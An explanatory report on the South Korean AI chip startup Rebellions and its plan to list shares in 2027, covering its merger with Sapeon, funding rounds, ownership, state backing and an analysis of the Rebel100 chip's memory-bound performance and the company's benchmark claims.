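# Rebellions' planned stock market listing: how the South Korean AI chip startup means to go public in 2027

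## The listing plan and the company behind it

Rebellions is a South Korean company that designs chips for running AI models. It plans to hold an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, and list on a stock exchange in the first half of 2027. Its co-founder and chief executive, Sunghyun Park, described the plan to Reuters on 8 July 2026. Park said the company is prioritizing Korea for now and may later offer American depositary receipts (ADRs), which are US-traded certificates that represent a foreign company's shares. According to *리벨리온, 내년 상반기 코스피 상장 추진⋯美 ADR도 검토* (황, 2026), Rebellions intended to finish its listing paperwork by the end of 2026, with the exact timing of the listing depending on the market.

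Park intended to list Rebellions on Kospi, the Korea Exchange's main market, though Kosdaq, its market for smaller and technology companies, has since become a possibility. Park told CNBC that the company's investors prefer Kospi because Rebellions is "well aligned with the Korean government megaproject" in AI infrastructure. Sharecast News' *Rebellions targets IPO in early 2027* (2026) reports the remark, along with Park's reason for listing now: "Real revenue is now being generated." That explains why a listing has become possible, but Sharecast News gives no figure for the revenue.

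Rebellions has not committed to any of these plans. The paperwork date is a target, though it is the date the company controls most. The listing date explicitly depends on the market. Park said he was watching its volatility, and 황 notes that both the Kospi date and the US plan could shift with it. Park said only that the company could list in the United States. Neither account mentions a share price, a number of shares or an amount to raise, which is normal about nine months before a listing but leaves very little to hold the company to.

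Park has also named a date before. In September 2024 he told Bloomberg Television that Rebellions might list as early as the end of 2025, and Ding (2024), in *Rebellions plans 2025 IPO as AI chip demand soars*, gave the window as late 2025 or early 2026. After the company's September 2025 funding round a 2026 listing still looked plausible to outsiders: KoreaTechDesk placed Rebellions in the "next AI IPO wave" beside two other Korean chip designers, DeepX and FuriosaAI, which it thought likely to list in 2026. So the current target is a year or more later than the original one. The product calendar seems to have moved too. Ding gave June 2025 for delivery of the next-generation chip that Rebellions was developing with Samsung, while Wang (2026), in *Rebellions readies Rebel100 shipments as AI inference demand grows*, reported that shipments of the new Rebel100 would begin in the second half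 of 2026. (A first delivery and the start of commercial shipments may be different milestones, so the true delay could be shorter than those dates suggest.)

Still, Rebellions is better prepared for its 2027 target than it was for its 2024 one. In September 2024 it had not completed its merger with a rival or chosen global banks for the offering. By July 2026 it had long since completed the merger, had raised $400 million that March, and had chosen JP Morgan and Samsung Securities to run the sale.

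As of early December 2026, no application by Rebellions to the Korea Exchange has become public. Park's deadline for the paperwork is still a few weeks away, so the absence of a filing is weak evidence either way. Market conditions look less favorable than the company would like. In *Rebellions CEO Sunghyun Park bets Korea's sovereign AI push will pay off*, Gordon (2026) wrote on 25 November of investors' skepticism toward AI stocks and a wave of shelved data center IPOs.

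### From startup to national champion

Park studied at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, earned a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, and worked in chip engineering at Intel, SpaceX and the bank Morgan Stanley. In 2020 Park returned to Korea and co-founded Rebellions. The co-founders Gordon names are Jinwook Oh, who had designed AI chips at IBM, and Hyo-eun Kim, who had developed deep-learning technology at a medical AI startup. Caproasia's *South Korea AI Chip Startup Rebellions Raised $400 Million* (2026) lists a fourth founder, Shin Sung-ho.

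Rebellions is a "fabless" company, which means it designs chips and pays another company to make them. Samsung Electronics manufactures its chips and has also been a shareholder since 2025. This arrangement spares Rebellions the enormous cost of a chip factory but makes it dependent on Samsung's production lines.

Rebellions' chips are neural processing units (NPUs), processors built for the calculations that neural networks perform. The company aims them at inference, which means running a model that has already been trained, as ChatGPT does each time it answers a question. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and many of its challengers have focused on inference because buyers there care a lot about cost. A model's owner pays for computation with every answer, so a cheaper chip saves money for as long as the service runs.

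By mid-2024 the startup had two chips, ION for the finance industry and ATOM for data centers, and had begun mass-producing ATOM that year. Sapeon, a domestic competitor, began as a chip research unit of SK Telecom, a large mobile carrier in the SK business group, which spun it off in 2016. According to SK Telecom's *SAPEON Korea and Rebellions Sign Definitive Merger Agreement*, Sapeon introduced Korea's first AI chip for data centers in 2020 and followed it with the X330 in November 2023.

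On 12 June 2024 SK Telecom announced that its subsidiary Sapeon and Rebellions would merge. SK Telecom and Rebellions regarded the next two to three years as a "golden time" for Korea to gain a foothold in the global AI chip market, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT Subsidiary Sapion to Merge with Rebellion*, and they wanted one national company to make the attempt. Rebellions had sales of about 2.7 billion won in 2023 (roughly $2 million) and Sapeon about 5.6 billion, and both lost money; Sapeon's operating loss was nearly 26 billion won. Both were paying for expensive chip designs and competing for the same few Korean customers.

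Park describes a stronger push from the government. Park told Gordon that the government said "We need one champion" and asked Samsung and SK Hynix to help and SK Telecom and KT to become customers. This is the recollection of an interested party, and SK Telecom presented the merger as the two companies' decision. Both accounts could be true, though, and the outcome broadly fits Park's. KT and its affiliates had invested 66 billion won in Rebellions, so the merger left the country's two leading mobile carriers backing the same chip designer.

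Rebellions and Sapeon settled the terms of their merger in August 2024. According to a release from Rebellions (2024), the ratio of their equity values was 2.4 to 1 in Rebellions' favor. Sapeon Korea would survive as the legal entity but take the Rebellions name, and Park and the existing Rebellions managers would run it. Asia Business Daily had reported in June that Rebellions would lead the merged company because startups can respond to the chip market faster than large corporations can.

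The 2.4-to-1 merger ratio gave Rebellions' shareholders about 71 percent of the combined company and Sapeon's about 29 percent. In June, Asia Business Daily had put Rebellions' value at 880 billion won, which at that ratio implies about 367 billion for Sapeon and roughly 1.25 trillion for the two together. When the merger closed on 2 December 2024, the newspaper's *Rebellion Completes Merger with Sapion... Becomes a 1 Trillion Won Unicorn Company* reported a value of 1.3 trillion won. That is close to 1.25 trillion, so the merger by itself added little to what investors thought the businesses were worth.

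Control of the merged company took more negotiating. SK Telecom had said in June that existing shareholders would sell no stock. By August, it and its sister companies SK Hynix and SK Square had agreed to sell 3 percent before the merger so that Rebellions' management would be the largest shareholder. According to Asia Business Daily's *Sapeon-Rebellion Sign Definitive Merger Agreement at 1 to 2.4 Corporate Valuation Ratio*, that means 3 percent of the merged company, which would reduce the Sapeon side's stake from about 29 percent to about 26. The main shareholders also agreed not to sell without one another's consent for a certain period.

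매일경제's *Rebellions finalizes merger, becomes AI semiconductor unicorn* (2024) described the SK companies as the largest shareholders but added that the management team's combined stake was larger. Perhaps the SK companies held more than any one founder but less than the founders together, though the article doesn't make this clear. Later funding rounds have changed the proportions. Ownership will matter again at the IPO, when investors will want to know who controls the company and when the large shareholders are free to sell.

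### What going public involves

A company sells shares to the public mainly to raise money that it never has to repay. This suits a chip designer, which has to pay for designing and manufacturing a new chip long before the chip brings in revenue. A listing also helps earlier investors, such as funds that eventually want cash, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. The Korean data company B2En is an indirect investor in Rebellions. It put 10 billion won into a private fund in 2024, and the fund's AI chip investment has since become a stake in Rebellions, which B2En publicized in August 2026. *비투엔, 리벨리온 IPO에 투자자산 주목* (양, 2026) reports that B2En described the IPO as under way and aimed at the first half of 2027. B2En benefits if people believe this, so its statement suggests that the target was still current in August but doesn't independently confirm it.

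In exchange, the company has to publish its accounts, answer to many more shareholders and have investors publicly revalue it every trading day.

A lead manager is the securities firm that prepares the offering, helps set the price and sells the shares, starting well before the listing. Large offerings often have more than one. When the Korean chip startup Dinotisia chose two, Digital Today reported that they would work with it on everything from a technology assessment to the exchange's preliminary review. For Rebellions, JP Morgan brings access to foreign investors, and Samsung Securities has been involved in the plan since at least September 2024.

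Kospi is home to Korea's largest companies, while Kosdaq's technology-based listing route admits companies on the strength of their technology, without requiring the usual profits. The choice affects which investors Rebellions attracts and what "market conditions" means for its listing. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix together make up more than half of Kospi's total value and account for almost all of its 135 percent rise over the preceding year, Fortune (2026) reported in July. Both also own shares in Rebellions. A bad month for memory chips could therefore hurt the Kospi index, Rebellions' best-known backers and demand for a new chip stock at the same time. Samsung's shares, for example, plunged in the week of Park's interviews even though the company had confirmed a 19-fold rise in quarterly earnings.

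A Korean listing formally begins with the preliminary listing review, in which the Korea Exchange examines a company before it may offer shares. Companies on the technology-based route first undergo an outside evaluation. MakinaRocks, an industrial AI company, for example, earned an A from each of two evaluators in November and announced on 3 March that it had passed the exchange's review, according to Asia Business Daily's *MakinaRocks Passes Preliminary KOSDAQ Listing Review...AI Company Begins IPO Journey*.

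After approval, the company and its lead manager file a securities registration statement, the legal document that describes the business and the offer, and then invite institutional investors to bid. The AI drug developer Innovo Therapeutics outlined the same steps when it won approval in October 2026, according to 양 (2026) in *이노보테라퓨틱스, 코스닥 상장예심 통과*. A revised law due to take effect on 13 November 2026 may add a stage, because it lets lead managers sound out demand before they fix the price range (Financial Services Commission, *FSC Proposes Revised Rules under FSCMA for Introducing Preliminary Book Building*, 2026).

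Lablup, a Korean company that makes software for running AI infrastructure, offers a recent example of how long a listing takes. It applied for review on 21 May 2026 and announced its approval on 31 July, as 이데일리's *래블업, 코스닥 상장예심 승인…공모 절차 본격화* (2026) reported. As of October, it was due to start trading on Kosdaq on 3 November, 166 days after it applied, according to 조 (2026), in *래블업 "AI 인프라 풀스택 기술로 글로벌 시장 공략*. If Rebellions needed the same time, it would have to apply by about 15 January 2027 to trade by the end of June. To trade by the end of March, it would have had to apply by mid-October 2026, before its own deadline for finishing the paperwork. One Kosdaq software company is weak evidence for a forecast, and a larger offering could go faster or slower. But the second quarter looks much more likely than the first, unless Rebellions has already applied without it being reported or moves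 much faster than Lablup did.

Rebellions would go public roughly as follows. Steps 1 to 3 are commercial groundwork and overlap, steps 4 and 5 are the formal process, and step 6 is optional.

1. Raise enough private money to design chips and pay for their manufacture.
2. Ship a product that customers can put to work, which for Rebellions now means the Rebel100.
3. Show sales, and a believable path from losses toward profit.
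4. Choose between Kospi and Kosdaq, apply to the Korea Exchange and pass its preliminary listing review.
5. File the registration statement, collect investors' bids, set the price and the date, and begin trading.
6. Reach US investors through ADRs once the Korean shares are trading.

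## Who has paid for Rebellions before the listing

Rebellions has raised about 1.3 trillion won since 2020, roughly half of it in a pre-IPO round in March 2026. A pre-IPO round is a sale of shares to private investors shortly before a planned listing. The won amounts below are from Asia Business Daily's *640 Billion Won in Combined Policy and Private Funding*. The dollar amounts are from Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup Rebellions Gets Funds at $1.4 Billion Value* (2025) and a release by Rebellions (2026).

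| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | Before 2024 | 92 billion won | – | Mirae Asset |
| Series B | 2024 | 185 billion won | About 880 billion won (June 2024) | Mirae Asset, with KT among the backers by mid-2024 |
| Series C | September 2025 | 350 billion won ($250 million) | $1.4 billion | Arm, Samsung Ventures, Pegatron's venture arm, Lion X Ventures, Korea Development Bank, Korelya Capital, Mirae Asset |
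| Pre-IPO | March 2026 | 640 billion won (about $400 million) | 3.4 trillion won ($2.34 billion) | National Growth Fund, Korea Development Bank, Mirae Asset |

(Bloomberg reported the Series C on 30 September 2025, but Digital Today dates it to November, perhaps because some investors joined late.)

Wowtale's *Rebellions Raises $424M in Pre-IPO Round as First Direct Investment* (2026) lists who invested in the March round. The National Growth Fund, a state-backed fund for strategic industries, put in 250 billion won, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank put in 50 billion. Mirae Asset, a Korean financial group, committed 300 billion, and existing shareholders supplied the remaining 40 billion.

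Mirae itself may have contributed much less than 300 billion won. Asia Business Daily's *Mirae Asset Venture Investment Leads Rebellions' 640 Billion Won Pre-IPO Round* puts its contribution at 120 billion won, and at 147 billion across all four rounds. The 300 billion may include money that Mirae gathered from others as lead investor. For instance, NH NongHyup Capital announced an investment of 5 billion won two weeks later, according to Asia Business Daily's *NH NongHyup Capital Invests 5 Billion Won in AI Semiconductor Company "Rebellions"*.

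The company's "$400 million" doesn't quite match 640 billion won either. Lee, writing for The Investor, converted the sum to $419 million, and Wowtale to $424 million. At those rates, $400 million is close to 600 billion won, the amount the state and Mirae supplied. The company may have left out the existing shareholders' 40 billion won, or it may have rounded down.

### What investors thought it was worth in March

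*리벨리온, 6400억 투자 유치...기업가치 3.4조* (전, 2026) reports a company announcement that Rebellions reached a valuation of 3.4 trillion won "with this investment". Asia Business Daily also gives 3.4 trillion won as the value after the investment. This post-money valuation includes the 640 billion won raised, so the pre-money valuation was 2.76 trillion won.

The company's English release gives the 3.4 trillion won valuation as $2.34 billion, at about 1,453 won to the dollar. Wowtale used a rate of about 1,508 and got $2.25 billion. In September, *비투엔, 130억 출자 리벨리온 몸값 3.4조…사업 협력 확대* (양, 2026) also equated 3.4 trillion won with $2.34 billion.

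The figure of about 3 trillion won is harder to explain. It comes from a July comparison of Korean chip startups by 박 (2026), *AI 반도체 유니콘… 상장 속도 늦춘다*, which doesn't give a basis for it. Exchange rates can't account for the gap, because $2.34 billion would equal 3 trillion won only at about 1,280 won to the dollar, far from any rate in the March coverage. The figure could be the pre-money value rounded up or the post-money value rounded down. Either way, it isn't evidence that Rebellions lost value between March and July.

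The company's valuation rose by $940 million in the six months after the Series C, but $400 million of that was new cash. The remaining $540 million is a gain of about 39 percent on the earlier $1.4 billion valuation, assuming that figure was also post-money.

Stock market investors might not have paid the same price. Mirae had held shares since the Series A, so a higher price in March raised the value of what it already owned. The National Growth Fund had a policy reason to invest, and it bought preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shareholders will not have. Still, both investors invested at that price, which makes it better evidence of Rebellions' value than the "around 5 trillion won" that Asia Business Daily reported as the expected value at listing.

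### Who owns the company

Exact stakes are hard to establish. Rebellions' March release names Aramco, Arm, Kindred Ventures, KT, Mirae Asset, Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom as backers but gives no percentages. NewsTomato's *SK텔레콤, AI 반도체 승부수에 지분법 손실 2.6배* (2026), which draws on filings in DART, the Financial Supervisory Service's public database of company accounts, gives none either. The stakes below are estimates from the amounts and valuations of the last two rounds, and they treat every preferred share as if it had already converted to an ordinary one.

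| Holder | What it put in or held | Rough stake after March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, SK Hynix and SK Square | About 26 percent of the merged company in December 2024 | 17 to 18 percent, if they bought and sold nothing afterwards |
| Founders and managers | Together more than the SK companies at the merger | Still more than the SK companies, on the same assumption |
| The state | 300 billion won in March | About 9 percent, plus the Korea Development Bank's earlier shares |
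| Mirae Asset | 120 to 300 billion won in March, plus earlier rounds | At least 3.5 percent |
| Samsung | Joined in 2025 | Unknown |
| Aramco | Invested through its venture arm, Wa'ed Ventures | Unknown |

The SK estimate is the least certain because existing shareholders had the right to buy into the March round and some did. Rebellions' registration statement should give the actual figure, and the notes to its audited accounts in DART may give it sooner.

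These holders want different things from a listing. Mirae's venture funds eventually need cash to return to their own investors. Samsung makes the chips, so money that Rebellions raises for production partly comes back to it as orders. SK Telecom told NewsTomato that it did not invest for a short-term profit and wants to secure a Korean AI chip industry. (It and KT are also customers, which matters for judging the company's sales.)

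SK Telecom does have a financial interest in the price, though. The share of Rebellions' losses that it records in its own accounts grew from 6.3 billion won in the first quarter of 2025 to 16.4 billion a year later. Its accounts also include about 347 billion won of goodwill and related adjustments from its investment in Rebellions, and it would have to write down the goodwill if the startup's prospects worsened enough. SK Telecom told NewsTomato that it has no reason to do so because Rebellions' valuation is high, but after a listing, daily trading would determine that valuation.

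One early investor, KB Securities, will also help set the offer price. 전 (2026) reported in *리벨리온, '초기 투자사' KB증권과 IPO 완주한다…한투는 결별* that in August 2026 Rebellions replaced Korea Investment & Securities, one of its lead managers, with KB. The change removed a conflict of interest, because Korea Investment had taken on the listing of Dnotitia, a chip startup in a legal dispute with Rebellions over an alleged technology leak. But it introduced a milder conflict, because KB gains as an investor if the shares sell for more, while buyers of new shares want a lower price.

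### What preferred shares and lock-ups mean for new shareholders

The National Growth Fund holds redeemable convertible preferred shares, which are common in Korean venture investment. The holder can convert them into ordinary shares or, under certain conditions, ask for its money back. Holders normally convert around the time of a listing, because ordinary shares are the ones that trade.

Converting preferred shares increases the number of ordinary shares. Suppose a company has 70 ordinary shares and 30 preferred shares that convert one for one, and it sells 10 new shares to the public. After conversion, the buyers own 10 of 110 shares, or about 9 percent. Buyers who overlook the conversion might think they own 10 of 80, or 12.5 percent. A valuation that counts the preferred shares from the start already allows for this, so the danger is mainly to someone who calculates the price per share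 without them. Some contracts also give preferred holders more ordinary shares if the offer price is low, which would further reduce new shareholders' stakes.

New shareholders also gain something from conversion. Once the preferred holders convert, they can no longer demand repayment ahead of everyone else.

Converting the shares should also make the accounts clearer. While preparing for its IPO, Rebellions adopted the Korean version of international accounting standards, under which the conversion right is a liability that grows with the company's value. NewsTomato reports that this produced a loss of 69.9 billion won in 2025, up from 19.6 billion in 2024. These losses involve no cash and stop once the shares convert, so results from before and after the listing are best compared without them.

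A lock-up is a period after a listing in which certain holders may not sell their shares. Korean listing rules generally impose one of at least six months on the largest shareholder, and lead managers often negotiate others. Lock-ups reassure buyers that insiders won't sell on the first day, but they also leave few shares to trade at first, so modest buying or selling can move the price a lot. When a lock-up ends, many shares can reach the market at once, and the price often falls in anticipation.

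This effect could be substantial for Rebellions. The March investors alone hold about 19 percent of the company. If the shares list well above the 3.4 trillion won valuation, these investors can take a profit as soon as they are free to sell. Rebellions has announced no lock-up terms, and the agreement from the merger restricts sales by the main shareholders only for a certain period. The useful numbers in the registration statement will be the share of the company that can trade on the first day and the date when each further block can be sold.

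### The state as shareholder

The government launched the National Growth Fund on 11 December 2025 to put 150 trillion won into high-tech industries over five years, according to the Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025). At least 15 trillion won is for direct investment in companies and another 35 trillion for indirect investment, according to the commission's *Vice Chairman speaks about importance of boosting investment support* (2026). The fund also makes loans. Its "K-Nvidia" project is meant to build up Korean AI chip companies, as part of a wider aim of making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

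Rebellions was the fund's first direct investment. Three earlier approvals had supported an offshore wind farm, a battery materials plant and a Samsung chip complex. The 250 billion won for Rebellions is to pay for mass production of the Rebel100 and development of the next chip, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Makes Direct Investment of 250 Billion Won*. A Financial Services Commission official told the newspaper that the investment should help share the "technical uncertainties and risks" of venture companies. This means the public also loses money if the chips don't sell. The fund's right to redeem its shares gives it some protection, but not much if Rebellions runs out of cash.

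The fund's later decisions are hard to reconcile with Park's account that the government wanted a single champion. On 28 May 2026, two months after approving an investment in Rebellions, the fund approved one in FuriosaAI, another Korean designer of inference chips. Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI* reports that 370 billion won of the total comes from the same state pool that supplied Rebellions' 250 billion, so FuriosaAI got almost 50% more from that pool. 박 describes the 800 billion as including matching private money, so that figure should be compared with Rebellions' whole 640 billion won round. 박 also puts FuriosaAI's valuation at 3.4 trillion won, the same as Rebellions' in March.

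Other signs also suggest that the government is supporting more than one AI chip company. The trade minister attended a strategy meeting on AI chip companies at FuriosaAI's offices in February, before either approval, and a Financial News headline, *Government to Foster 'National AI Champions'* (2026), used the plural. In July the science ministry agreed with the US chipmaker AMD to test AMD's processors together with Korean NPUs. 권 (2026), in *[사이드B] '엔비디아 대항마' 리벨리온, 젠슨 황 손잡나…GPU+NPU 협력 주목* discusses five Korean designers in connection with that project, including Rebellions and FuriosaAI.

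Park's account is wrong about current policy. Park may have been remembering the period around the 2024 merger, when officials could well have wanted fewer competitors. But the same fund is now also paying for a competitor's chips, so a buyer of the shares shouldn't pay extra for exclusive state support.

### Does sovereign AI make a good investment?

Sovereign AI means chips and models that do not depend on foreign suppliers. The case for it is much like the case for insurance. A country that runs its hospitals, banks and ministries on AI could be badly hurt if a foreign government restricted exports or a foreign supplier put other customers first. A domestic chip limits the damage even if it is somewhat worse than the best foreign one, and it gives Korean buyers bargaining power. Korea also has unusually many models of its own to run. Gordon cites a Stanford count of "notable" AI models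 in which Korea has eight, third after the United States with 59 and China with 35.

Independence from the US may also attract customers abroad. LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Nvidia se rapproche de Rebellions, l'étoile montante coréenne* (2026) attributes Rebellions' international success to its freedom from US export quotas, and Asia Business Daily reports that the company is pursuing sovereign AI projects in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere in the Middle East. A Saudi customer would still depend on a foreign supplier, though not an American one.

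Gordon also raises the main objection, that sovereign programs may produce chips and models that are less capable and less efficient. That could happen because designing an advanced chip costs about the same whether it sells in the thousands or the millions, so a company with a small home market has to recover more of the cost from each chip. Customers who buy for patriotic or political reasons also put less pressure on the company to improve. High costs are a disadvantage in inference, which Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told Gordon is "highly cost-sensitive." He said a $2 price difference could decide which AI company a customer chooses.

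Park answers that Rebellions doesn't need a patriotic premium. Park says the company claims only one hardware metric, "Tokens per second, per dollar, per watt", where tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes. If the Rebel100 leads on that measure, the objection fails. If it doesn't, Rebellions has to make up the difference with the sovereignty argument, which can only persuade customers who fear losing access to foreign chips. That would seriously limit Rebellions, because its March release lists expansion in the United States first among its plans, and American buyers have no reason to pay more for Korea's independence from foreign chips.

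In practice the independence is partial. Samsung's factories and SK Hynix's memory are Korean, but Rebellions also works with the British company Arm and the American chip company Marvell. On 9 November 2026 SK Telecom announced a "Korean sovereign AI" system that combines Rebellions' NPUs with Nvidia's processors (정, 2026, *SKT·엔비디아·리벨리온 뭉쳤다···한국형 소버린 AI 구축 시동*). The partners plan to test it in a working data center. The system could reduce the number of Nvidia chips Korea needs and give Rebellions a valuable reference customer, but every such system would still need some Nvidia processors.

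Closer ties with Nvidia could also change the listing plan. Park met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in California in August. *Nvidia is in talks with chip designer Rebellions* (Dina, 2026) raised the possibility of a license-and-hire deal, in which Nvidia would pay for technology and recruit staff without buying the company. In September, 권 found no confirmation of a partnership or takeover, and noted that a foreign takeover might need the trade ministry's approval if Rebellions' technology counts as nationally protected. Funds that want cash might find a generous offer from Nvidia an attractive alternative to an IPO. Accepting it would defeat the purpose of the government's investment, and LeMagIT points out that Rebellions would lose its export advantage if Nvidia bought it.

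## The chips Rebellions sells and how to judge them

Buyers of Rebellions' shares will mostly be paying for the prospects of one chip, the Rebel100. For much of the work of answering a question, an AI chip's speed depends on how fast it can read its memory, but the figure chipmakers advertise most is the number of calculations a chip can do per second.

### What a chip does when a language model answers

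A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a series of calculations that uses them. The chip first runs all of a question's tokens through the model in one pass, a stage called prefill. It then produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. This second stage is called decoding.

Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each (an 8-bit format such as FP8) fills 70 gigabytes. Each token needs about two calculations per parameter, so a 2,000-token prompt needs about 280 trillion calculations. At the Rebel100's rated speed of 2,048 trillion FP8 calculations per second, that takes 0.14 seconds. Reading the weights from memory takes only about 0.015 seconds, and the chip can reuse each weight across the whole prompt.

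In decoding, the chip must reread all 70 gigabytes for every token, while the calculations for that token take less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so the arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time. Hertz (2026), in *Exclusive CEO Interview*, traces the problem to two decades in which arithmetic speed grew much faster than memory speed.

This gives a simple ceiling for one user and a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token. The chip can't produce more tokens per second than its memory bandwidth divided by the bytes it reads per token. Rebellions lists a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second in the chip's data sheet, Rebellions' *Rebel100* (2025), so:

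4,800 GB per second ÷ 70 GB per token ≈ 69 tokens per second

More bandwidth or fewer bytes per weight would raise this ceiling, but faster arithmetic would not. The 4.8 terabytes per second is a nominal rate. Rebellions also advertises "2.7TB/s effective bandwidth" on its product page, *Rebel100*, which would lower the ceiling to about 39 tokens per second.

Serving many users at once greatly changes the result, because the chip can read each weight once and use it for everyone's next token. But it also has to store and read a separate cache of intermediate results from each user's conversation so far. For Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the cache for a 3,000-token conversation takes about half a gigabyte at one byte per number. The table gives the resulting ceilings at the full 4.8 terabytes per second.

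| Users at once | Data read for each round of tokens | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5 GB | 68 | 68 |
| 32 | 86 GB | 56 | 1,790 |
| 100 | 120 GB | 40 | 4,000 |
| 140 | 140 GB | 34 | 4,800 |

Going from one user to 100 multiplies the total output by almost 60 and slows each user by about 40 percent. The Rebel100's 144 gigabytes of memory fill up soon after 140 users. The arithmetic units could in principle handle about 14,600 tokens per second, so memory is the limit for conversations of this length. With short conversations, the caches shrink, more users fit, and arithmetic speed starts to matter. A speed in tokens per second therefore means little without the number of users, which engineers call the batch size.

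Many recent models are not dense. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its weights for each token. Qwen3 235B, a Chinese model that Rebellions has demonstrated on its new chip, uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time. A single user's token then requires reading only about 22 gigabytes, but all 235 still have to be in memory, which takes at least two Rebel100 cards. (With many users the saving shrinks, because their tokens call on different experts.)

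### From ATOM to Rebel100

Rebellions' first data center chip, ATOM, dates from before large language models dominated the market. *ATOMUS* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a chip for tasks with strict deadlines, such as high-frequency trading. Samsung makes it on a 5-nanometer process, and it can do 32 trillion 16-bit calculations per second.

The larger ATOM-Max card is four times as fast and has 64 gigabytes of the kind of memory that graphics cards use. Rebellions' *ATOM-Max (RBLN-CA25)* (2024) lists its memory bandwidth as 256 gigabytes per second, but the product page, Rebellions' *ATOM Max (RBLN-CA25)*, lists 1,024. The higher figure is probably right, since it also appears in a later version of the 2024 brief. A 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per weight doesn't fit in 64 gigabytes, so a customer would have to split it across cards.

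The Rebel100 addresses both the capacity and the bandwidth problem with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Hertz explains that Cerebras and Groq, which also compete with Nvidia, instead keep a model's data in SRAM, memory built into the processor. SRAM holds far less than HBM but is faster, so it suits customers who will pay extra for quick answers. HBM suits high-volume services, where the cost of each token matters more than speed.

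The Rebel100 is the chip Rebellions used to call REBEL-Quad. The company has published the same white paper, *Peta-Scale SoC for Massive AI Serving*, with each name. The web address printed in the Rebel100 version (2025) still ends in "rebel-quad".

"Quad" refers to the chip's four chiplets, small dies that work together in one package. According to Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026*, an account of Rebellions' talk at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference, each chiplet measures 320 square millimeters and has its own 36-gigabyte stack of HBM3E memory. Samsung makes the chiplets on a 4-nanometer process and packages them. Links between the chiplets pass data in about 11 nanoseconds, which lets software treat all four as one processor.

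Chip factories can't print a single die larger than 858 square millimeters, Digital Today (2026) notes, and the Rebel100's four chiplets total 1,280. Small dies also waste less silicon, because a manufacturing defect ruins one small piece instead of a large one. Still, Tom's Hardware says the Rebel100 uses considerably more silicon than Nvidia's H200 to reach similar performance. That probably raises its cost, though the better yield offsets some of the difference.

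The chip's power draw has risen since Rebellions first described it. In November 2024, Rebellions' *REBEL (RBLN-CR13)* (2024) listed 350 watts. The current data sheet lists "up to 600W", 71 percent more, for the same computing speed and amount of memory. Power can briefly surge to twice the rated level when many cores start together, so Rebellions staggers their start times and added capacitor dies to steady the supply.

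Customers will mostly buy the Rebel100 in complete racks. Rebellions' *RebelRack* (2026) describes a rack of 32 cards that draws at most 28 kilowatts, or 875 watts per card including the ordinary processors, networking and cooling fans. Hertz gives 5 to 7 kilowatts for the rack, which can't be right at full load, since 32 cards at 600 watts already need 19 kilowatts. A rack contains four servers, so 7 kilowatts is probably the figure for one server. Rebellions' *RebelPOD for Inference* (2026) describes a larger system, which in its smallest version has eight racks with 256 cards and draws at most 224 kilowatts.

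### Rebellions' speed tests

Rebellions ran every test in the table below, and only the ATOM results come from a standard benchmark with common rules.

| Chip | Compared with | Model | Batch size | Precision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | Nvidia T4 | ResNet-50 | One query at a time | Not stated | 0.24 ms per query against 0.82 ms |
| ATOM | Nvidia T4 | BERT-Large | One query at a time | Not stated | 4.3 ms per query against 6.1 ms |
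| ATOM-Max | Nvidia L40S | Llama 3 70B | Not stated | Not stated | About 2.3 times the tokens per second |
| Rebel100 | None | Llama 3.3 70B | One user | Not stated | 56.8 tokens per second |
| Rebel100, two cards | Nvidia H200 | Llama 3.3 70B | Not stated | FP8 | About 1.6 times the tokens per second, 3.2 times per watt |

Rebellions' *ATOM Performance* collects the ATOM results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies test their own hardware under shared rules and review one another's submissions. These results are the most trustworthy in the table but the least useful for judging the company now, because neither model tested produces long answers token by token. ResNet-50 classifies images, and BERT-Large analyzes text. Nvidia's T4, a low-power chip, was also already old by the time of the 2023 test.

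Rebellions' *ATOM Max CA25 Product brief 2025* (2024) gives the factor of 2.3 for the ATOM-Max. The other version of the brief gives 2.5, using a slightly different version of Llama. The gap is small, but neither version includes enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

The Rebel100's 56.8 tokens per second is easier to check against the ceiling. Rebellions used a prompt of about 2,000 tokens and an answer of the same length. If the model ran on one package at one byte per weight, the chip reached 83 percent of its 69-token ceiling, which would be a very good result. It couldn't have used two bytes per weight in the ordinary way, because the ceiling would then be only 34. But generating 56.8 tokens per second at 70 gigabytes each would require reading about 4 terabytes per second, well above the "effective" 2.7. Perhaps the 2.7 figure covers only part of the memory system, since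 Tom's Hardware reports a similar maximum, 2.6 terabytes per second, for each of the engines that move data around the chip. Otherwise the test must have used more than one package or some technique that reduces reading. Rebellions could settle this by publishing the precision and the number of packages.

The comparison with the H200 matters most for Rebellions' sales pitch. Rebellions claims 3.2 times the efficiency, based on 1.6 times the throughput at half the power. But the Rebel100 is rated at up to 600 watts and the H200 at 700, so at maximum power the advantage would be about 1.9 times. The Rebel100 may well draw much less than its maximum in this test. However, Rebellions bases its GPU figures on "public data or third-party benchmarks", so it may not have measured both chips under the same conditions. If it compared its own chip's measured power draw with the H200's rated power, the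 3.2 figure is too high.

Even 1.6 times the H200's throughput is surprising, because the two chips have the same memory bandwidth and nearly the same computing speed. The Rebel100 could achieve it by making much better use of similar hardware, which Rebellions says it designed the chip to do. But a badly chosen batch size or poorly tuned software on the Nvidia side could produce the same gap.

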